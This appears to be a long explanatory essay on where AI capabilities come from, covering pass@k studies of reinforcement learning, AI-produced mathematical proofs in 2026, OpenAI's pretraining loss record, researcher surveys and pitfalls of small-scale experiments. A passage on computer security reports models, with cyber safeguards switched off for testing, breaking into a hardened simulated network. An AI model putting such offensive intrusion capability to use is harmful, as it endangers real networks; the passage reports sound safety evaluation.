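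With a fully open model, researchers can look for the training stage at which a behaviour first appears. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this for the word "wait" in OLMo-3's solutions. After the main stage of pretraining, the word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data, it appeared about 4 times per 1,000 tokens. The developers had included written-out reasoning in the mid-training data. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 4 or 5 to nearly 13.

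Models whose base did not use the word "wait" rarely learned to use it from rewards. In 18 such runs, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one of the resulting models wrote "wait" at all regularly. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet it used the word only four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that developers trained on written-out reasoning learned to use it.

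Models thus pick up the habit of writing "Wait" mostly from text, so the word's frequency is a poor measure of the effect of reinforcement learning. But Kou and colleagues traced the habit to a stage of training, not to particular documents, and a model can check its work without using the word. The large gains in accuracy need a separate explanation. The model that started at 10.8% scored that low partly because the prompt format suited it badly, so some of its improvement may have come from recovering from that prompt.

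Mid-training makes it harder to tell how little supervision a model has had. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that its Granite-3.3-8B model solved 16.9% of a set of mathematics problems as a base model, 75.5% after mid-training and 79.5% after subsequent reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning might have added more if it had come first. *Front-Loading Reasoning* notes that developers increasingly include reasoning data in mid-training and disclose little about it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data for the Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers used to reproduce DeepSeek's result, also contained questions joined to answers, because these models answered best with no text around the question.

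### Success in one attempt and in a hundred

A reward might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might make the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. A common way to distinguish these is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. In the invented example below, a test has 100 problems of four kinds.

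| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on 40 easy problems | 60% | 95% |
| Success per attempt on 30 hard problems | 5% | 40% |
| Success per attempt on 10 other hard problems | 5% | 0% |
| Success per attempt on 20 very hard problems | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | 26% | 50% |
| **pass@10** | 56% | 70% |
| **pass@100** | 80% | 70% |

Training nearly doubles the score on a single attempt. But given 100 attempts, the base model solves more problems than the trained model, because training has eliminated its rare successes on ten of them. The two models solve the same number at about 27 attempts.

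Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, across tests of mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

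Lucky guesses might inflate the base model's score when it has hundreds of attempts. To check, the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. Luck also probably doesn't explain the same pattern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

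They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised the curve at every k. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones, while distillation could add new ones. They left open whether much longer training would change this.

How much this conclusion matters depends on what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct proof. At a more realistic k of 1,000, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once, so the solution is within its reach by this measure. But a user who can't check the answers can't tell which one is right. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the user has in practice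 gained something new, even though the model could occasionally produce the solution before.

Later experiments mostly agree with Yue and colleagues about open models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also reports that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from learning the answer format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test of a 14-billion-parameter model in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is one problem in thirty, so it is weak evidence by itself.

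*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the versions they started from, all of which could already write long chains of reasoning. Models usually have a limit on solution length and score zero if they reach it before answering. When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, most of the change in score came from whether the models finished within it. When the limit was high enough for them to finish, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Solving problems that the earlier model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets.

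### Longer training and new combinations

Several researchers have replied that Yue and colleagues studied training that was too short or tasks that left the model too little to discover. *ProRL*, from NVIDIA, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. But according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to fall. When Yang tested a later ProRL model on physics problems at the length limit used in its training, the whole gain came from finishing its answers within that limit. This result doesn't rule out new strategies on other kinds of task.

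A different reply is that new skills come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They used made-up operations on strings of letters. In such a task, a model might know how to reverse a string and how to double its first letter, and have to learn to do one after the other.

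*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides a stronger test because its researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. They pretrained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The reinforcement-trained model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when the pretrained model had far more attempts.

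Both sides can be right, because a base model may be able to do every step of a problem but almost never solve the whole problem. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and even 1,000 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance of success. If further training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, its chance of solving the problem in one attempt rises to 53%.

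To achieve this, reinforcement learning would have to start with problems shorter than six steps. If all the solutions in a group fail, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time even when the success rate is 1%, and almost always when it is one in a million. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on a base model fails if the problems are too hard for the model to find correct solutions.

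In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve two kinds of algebra problem separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of them helped only if earlier training had included some two-part chains. The paper describes this as in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the model needed a few examples of chaining to succeed often enough to earn any reward.

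*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. The best-supported position in 2026 is that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but the effect depends heavily on pretraining and the choice of problems, and the usual training of open models seems to produce little of it.

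A little human or machine guidance can make a large difference at that boundary. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Developers can run a similar search before paying for a long training run. If a base model never solves a type of problem in hundreds of attempts, they have little reason to expect rewards alone to teach it to, and a few dozen worked solutions may be a cheaper way to start.

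## Results from the most capable systems of 2026

Outsiders can't run controlled comparisons like these on the most capable systems, because developers disclose little about the systems' data and training. One solved problem can prove that such a system has a capability without showing whether scale, data or post-training produced it, just as a medical case report can prove that recovery is possible but rarely what caused it.

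### New proofs in mathematics

The clearest cases come from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, in a finite time, the flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity grows without limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves) found the result under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents ran on a model that the company had not released.

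A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had tried the model on roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. Each result solves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Almost all of them came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

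The success rate was therefore about 9%. Knowing the number of attempts makes this release more useful than most case reports, because the successes alone wouldn't show whether the model makes progress on one open problem in ten or one in a million. But the 372 include partial progress, and OpenAI chose the problems, so the rate could be quite different for problems someone else picks.

On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers. Both are calculated from all the products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of these products and adds the rest, while the permanent adds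 them all. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but a standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

### What the training data could have contained

Language models have found proofs that nobody had found before, which contradicts some critics' argument that the models only repeat their training data. The data may have held the statement of the problem, failed attempts and proofs of related results, but not the solution. Many of the results, including those on Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP, also come with versions that the proof checker Lean can verify step by step, so they are more than text that looks like a proof.

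The proofs still don't meet Rogers and Luccioni's strictest definition of emergence, which requires that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the answer. Although the solutions were missing from the training data, the literature contains a vast number of proofs to learn from, and sometimes the key method as well. Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof used an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Most proofs by human mathematicians wouldn't meet this definition either.

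Private material makes it even harder to know what data a model has used. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had accessed their Codex sessions or been trained on them. By his account, OpenAI said that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins. He said that the model had independently solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by totally different means.

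Without access to the training data, nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether there was a leak. A leak could have helped with one proof, but it is a poor explanation for hundreds of results in different areas.

### Help during training and help during use

The use of a single prompt shows that people gave the model little help while it worked on a problem, but not how much they helped during training. OpenAI published the October manuscripts with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of compute and statistics on the problems attempted, but did not describe the training data or method. The model could have produced the same 722 manuscripts whether it learned mostly from pretraining on ordinary text, from rewards for correct answers to millions of exercises, or from worked solutions that mathematicians wrote to train it.

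Mathematics is also an unlikely place to find an unplanned capability, because developers have trained models heavily for it. A program can check a numerical answer or a formal proof, which makes rewards easy to compute. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that training with checkable rewards received most of the field's attention while pretraining went on improving in the background. Mathematical skill in a model trained for mathematics is not unplanned, though the level it reaches may still be a surprise.

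The Navier–Stokes result also depended on human choices about how to use the model. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and after a "step change" in its model's performance. Thousands of agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, the company's public model at the time, took another 17 to write and verify the proof in Lean. Choosing to commit that much work to a problem is a form of guidance, even if nobody suggests a line of the proof.

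### Sudden and gradual progress in computer security

A first solution to a famous problem is always sudden, because a single problem is either solved or unsolved. A score over many problems can show earlier progress. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) reports that the unreleased model passed nearly 48% of a set of selected open mathematics problems, almost three times the best result of GPT-6 Astra. Astra must therefore have passed about 16%, so the improvement was big but started well above zero.

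Security tests allow a closer comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers its hardest network, which has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, 11 and 12 respectively (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended.

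Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on graded tests. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench uses long scenarios in which the model must plan and recover from setbacks. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* alongside those from AISI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
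| AISI's hardest network, finished runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's scores show that GPT-5.6 Sol already had a good deal of the skill, although the first row alone suggests that it appeared suddenly in the next model. A pass-or-fail score on a long task can make such progress look like a leap, just as exact match does for long answers. But most of the graded scores also at least doubled between the two models, so the metric can't account for the whole change. The previous step was much smaller, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates that model only slightly above GPT-5.5.

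The jump from never succeeding to always succeeding may also reflect which models AISI tested. On an earlier, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. A model slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra might likewise have succeeded in only some attempts on the harder network, but AISI's comparison doesn't include one. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

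Two models that pass every time can still differ in how long they take and how much they cost. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

It is hard to say whether any of this skill was unplanned. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to do better at several specialised security tasks. An outsider therefore can't assume that a general-purpose OpenAI model learned its security skills only as a by-product of learning to program.

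### Steady doubling

Some measures of advanced skills have risen at a fairly constant rate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so better programming could not raise the score. On eight open-ended tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

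If the trend was steady, the best models were less than a third as efficient as the experts nine months before Opus 5.5 and drew level with them about three and a half months before it. The news that AI chooses experiments better than experts would have seemed sudden on the day the models passed them, even though the trend did not change that day. The programmer Simon Willison described a similar experience with coding models. He wrote in January that a gradual improvement had tipped models across "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems suddenly became possible (Willison, 2026).

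*METR Time Horizons* describes another measure that has risen steadily, from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it grew about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. The earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months. A trend can be smooth for a year or two and still be a poor guide to the next two, because the rate can change.

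### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

All these scores come from models that have been through post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of pretraining alone. He argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. To track that process, OpenAI measured how well its base models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training.

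The table lists some of the published losses and the typical probability of the correct token that corresponds to each. The losses are as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Point in the record | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing ground-breaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
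| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. They left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the fit.

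A standard scaling law predicts the opposite of an acceleration if compute grows by the same factor every year. From L = E + aC^(−b), the rate at which loss falls is

fall in loss per year = b × g × (L − E)

where g is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of compute. As the loss L approaches the irreducible loss E, the fall gets slower. For it to become seven times faster while b and E stay the same, g has to rise at least sevenfold.

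Whether that is plausible depends on how fast compute was growing before. If OpenAI's pretraining runs had been growing fourfold a year, they would now have to grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, every year, which is impossible. If they had been growing by only 20% a year, they would now have to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In that case, the old law could have held throughout, with OpenAI returning to larger runs after a pause.

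Some evidence supports the idea of a pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss a fixed scaling law can explain.

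### How much of the progress to credit to scale

OpenAI may also have changed how it trains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times. A scaling law holds only for a fixed training recipe. If the design changed, the constants that researchers fitted earlier would no longer apply and forecasts based on them would be too pessimistic, though the laws themselves would not be refuted.

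The test sample is computer code, so training on more code should also lower this loss, even if the model improves less on other kinds of text.

OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Another concern, which thezvi mentions, is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Suppose a file makes 1,000 tokens under the old method and 900 under the new one. An older model with a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 910 on the file. A newer model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 1.01. Without a correction, the newer model would look worse by 0.10, which is more than four years of progress at the old rate. This error could hide earlier improvement and exaggerate the later acceleration.

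The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with the view that progress comes from pretraining alone. OpenAI's models became far more useful between 2023 and late 2025, and thezvi concludes that almost all of this came from post-training and the shift to models that reason in writing before they answer. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the contribution of such changes for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, scores on a broad capabilities index still rose about 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to models from companies such as OpenAI.

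Progress outside pretraining also seems to depend on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on all its measures except WeirdML V2, a test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

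Lower loss does appear to improve capabilities in its own right. draganover collects evidence that links it to how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This fits Raschka's view that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. On this view, pretraining and post-training multiply each other's effects, so scale accounts for no fixed share of the progress.

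OpenAI stated its expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, which is rare for capabilities at this level. But it named no task or score, so almost any impressive result in that range could count as a success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

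## What researchers believe and how they justify their methods

Surveys are a rough measure of opinion, but they suggest that fewer researchers expect larger models to gain new capabilities than it seems from outside the field. Opinions are weaker evidence than tested forecasts, and they affect the outcome of a training run less than the many small decisions that go into it. Researchers usually make those decisions by comparing methods on small models, so how much anyone should trust the methods used in large models depends partly on how reliable those comparisons are.

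### Surveys about scale

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

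One survey statement was that scaling up established techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents who took a side agreed, but on average respondents guessed that 47% would. This was the largest gap between actual and guessed agreement for any statement in the survey.

Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, and the researchers counted each choice as the middle of its range. Someone with no idea would probably have chosen 40–60%, which counted as 50%. The guesses also varied a lot. The average guess therefore doesn't necessarily mean that respondents thought their colleagues were evenly split, but few seem to have known how unpopular the statement was. Michael and colleagues warn that such mistakes affect research, because writers often build arguments on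 premises that they wrongly believe most of the field accepts.

A researcher could reject the claim that scale will solve any important problem, which 17% accepted, and still expect a larger model to gain many useful abilities. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, though the survey let respondents use their own definition. However, 72% also thought the field focused too much on scale, and about half thought some important problems would require structures from linguistic theory or strong assumptions designed by experts.

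The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about AGI more directly in a survey for its report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly at universities (AAAI, 2025). Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). In the same survey, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

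These answers concern whether scale is sufficient for AGI, a much higher standard than whether it will bring useful new capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling laws will keep delivering gains in capability at the largest budgets from the question of whether those gains will add up to general intelligence. Someone who expects the gains to continue but to fall short of AGI would have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey. Those gains would still be enough for a developer who wants a model that translates or programs better.

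In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields whether systems based on language models are intelligent. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. The share who strongly disagreed was 31% for current systems and 16% for future ones.

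Whether current systems are intelligent depends partly on what the word means. Most respondents associated intelligence with generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and between 54% and 59% thought that current systems lacked each of these. About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. Respondents whose own goal was to create intelligent technology were also more likely to call current systems intelligent. They may have chosen that goal because they were already optimistic, or they may have become optimistic through the work.

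More recent studies report disagreement on other questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth in capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains in capability are.

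### Who answered, and when

All these surveys relied on volunteers. Michael and colleagues estimate that 6,323 people met their criteria, so about 5% of them responded. If those 327 people had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 17% agreement figure would be about four percentage points. But if 40% of the people who didn't respond would have agreed with the statement, agreement in the whole group would be about 39%, and no one could tell that from the collected answers.

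The sample was unbalanced in ways that probably affected the results. For instance, 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. They were more likely than respondents in Europe (61% versus 31%) to think that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and people who held that view were more likely to believe in scale.

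The AAAI respondents chose both whether to take the survey and which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered questions on reasoning and 31% on AI with a physical body, such as robots. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have chosen the topic because they already had strong opinions on it. Another 86 people began the survey by Højer and colleagues but did not finish it. Many stopped after the questions about their background, just before being asked what they meant by intelligence.

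Academics greatly outnumbered people from industry in all three surveys. The researchers with the most direct experience of very large training runs work at a few companies that have a financial interest in optimism about scale. Academics don't share that interest, but they have less to contribute if only the largest budgets count. In the NLP survey, respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence over it, though the correlation (0.43) doesn't show which opinion came first.

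The surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. All three ended before AI systems produced the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. The phrases "established existing techniques" and "current AI approaches" have also changed meaning. In 2022 they would mostly have suggested larger pretrained models with better prompts, but by 2026 they would include long reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A later system that used other techniques does not refute a respondent who thought those of 2022 were not enough. We also cannot infer from the old answer what the same person would say about the newer techniques.

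### What researchers accept as support for a method

Researchers who doubt that scale is sufficient may still use it because it keeps improving their results. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, to study how researchers justify their work. They recorded line by line which qualities each paper presented as a strength. Of the 59 values they found, the most common included performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

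This list gives researchers more reason to show that a new method beats an old one than to check whether the old method would have done just as well with more care. Quantitative evidence doesn't solve the problem, because a table of precise scores can still contain an unfair comparison. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 67% agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, though some respondents weren't sure what "dubious" meant. It could refer to unsound experiments or to sound experiments about unimportant things.

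Researchers also publish little about how they come to trust a result. In *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon (2023) interviewed ten data scientists at a US national laboratory about their neural network projects. The interviewees compared their results with published ones, examined loss curves and error rates, and adjusted settings by trial and error. They all described choosing settings as one of the most ambiguous parts of the work. One said there was no way to know whether the model and its settings were right. Another wanted someone who knew neural networks to check whether the results looked as they should.

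When researchers compare a new result with published ones, they will probably investigate if a programming error makes the score surprisingly low, but they may not notice an error that brings the score close to the published figure. One interviewee found errors in a model's results and took a long time to trace them to data preparation. Published work was also hard to reproduce because papers often omitted details such as settings the researchers had tried and rejected.

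Ten interviews at one laboratory can't show how common these habits are, and the interviewees were mostly improving networks for specific applications, not pretraining large language models. But developers of large models also find it hard to judge whether they have tried enough settings, and each attempt costs them far more.

### From a small experiment to a large run

Developers can't try every idea at full size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that a single run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million, if the amount of data grows in proportion to the model. Even so, experiments now cost more in total than the final training run. Researchers typically start with a new method that does well in small runs. They compare it with the existing method, called the baseline, and remove the new method's parts one at a time to see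 which matter, which is called ablation. If the method still looks good, they adopt it in a large run.

Suppose a team designs a new type of layer and tries 16 combinations of settings for it, because nobody yet knows which ones suit it, but only 4 for the old layer. If the two layers are equally good and the results are independent draws from the same distribution, the best of the 20 runs will use the new layer 80% of the time. The comparison is fair only if the team has tuned both layers equally well, but the team gave the new layer more chances to produce the best result.

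This problem is worst for the smallest models, which need the most tuning for a fair test. Lourie and colleagues found that 8% of combinations were good at 4 million parameters and 28% at 134 million. At those rates, four random combinations would include a good one 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger. The smaller model would need 16 combinations to reach 73%.

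Unequal tuning has misled researchers. *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study by Melis and colleagues of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Newer designs had appeared to be better, but LSTMs outperformed them when properly regularised, meaning suitably limited in how closely they could fit their training data.

The team also has to rule out luck. Suppose the new layer has no effect and scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table shows how often the layer will still score at least one point above the baseline, assuming normally distributed scores and independent comparisons.

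| Result produced by chance alone | One run of each method | Five runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| One useless idea appears at least a point better | 24% | 6% |
| At least one of ten useless ideas appears at least a point better | 94% | 44% |
| The apparent winner does so again with new seeds | 24% | 6% |

A team that tries ten useless ideas once each will almost always find an apparent improvement. If it publishes only that idea, readers can't know about the other nine. Rerunning the apparent winner with new seeds is a much better test, because the team can no longer choose the luckiest result. Herrmann and colleagues also cite work on deep reinforcement learning by Henderson and colleagues, which found that random seeds and code differences could make even baseline results difficult to reproduce.

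Researchers next run an ablation, removing parts of the method to measure how much each contributes. The results are easy to interpret if each part contributes separately, but their effects often overlap. Suppose the baseline scores 60%, either of two changes alone raises it to 64%, and both together raise it to 65%. Removing either change from the full method lowers the score by only one point, so the team may conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both would lower it by five. The team may also have chosen its settings for the full method, so a reduced version could score badly because those settings no longer suit it. A fair ablation therefore requires retuning after each removal.

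Even a properly tuned small experiment can favour the wrong method if the ranking changes with scale. In the invented example below, the loss is 1.7 + C^(−0.10) for the old layer and 1.7 + 0.9C^(−0.08) for the new one, where C is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Compute relative to the smallest run | Loss with the old layer | Loss with the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
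| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

The new layer starts with a clear advantage, but the old one overtakes it at about 190 times the compute. A team that tested only the smallest size would adopt the worse layer for its large run. A second test with 100 times the compute would have shown the team that the advantage had almost disappeared.

The mistake becomes hard to detect once the large run begins. Developers rarely pay for a second run of the same size without the change, so they can't see how well the old layer would have performed. If the new model is better than the last one, they may credit the layer with some improvements that came from more compute or better data. A forecast from the old layer's scaling law can partly replace that comparison, provided the rest of the training recipe stays the same.

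### A settled question, tested again on small models

Lourie and colleagues tested whether careful small experiments could have answered a real design question, namely where to apply normalisation in a transformer. A normalisation layer rescales the numbers that pass through a network, which helps keep training stable. The original transformer normalised after adding each block's output to its input, which is called post-norm. Most later models used pre-norm, which normalises before the block. Lourie and colleagues say researchers needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is clearest in deep models, which are expensive to train.

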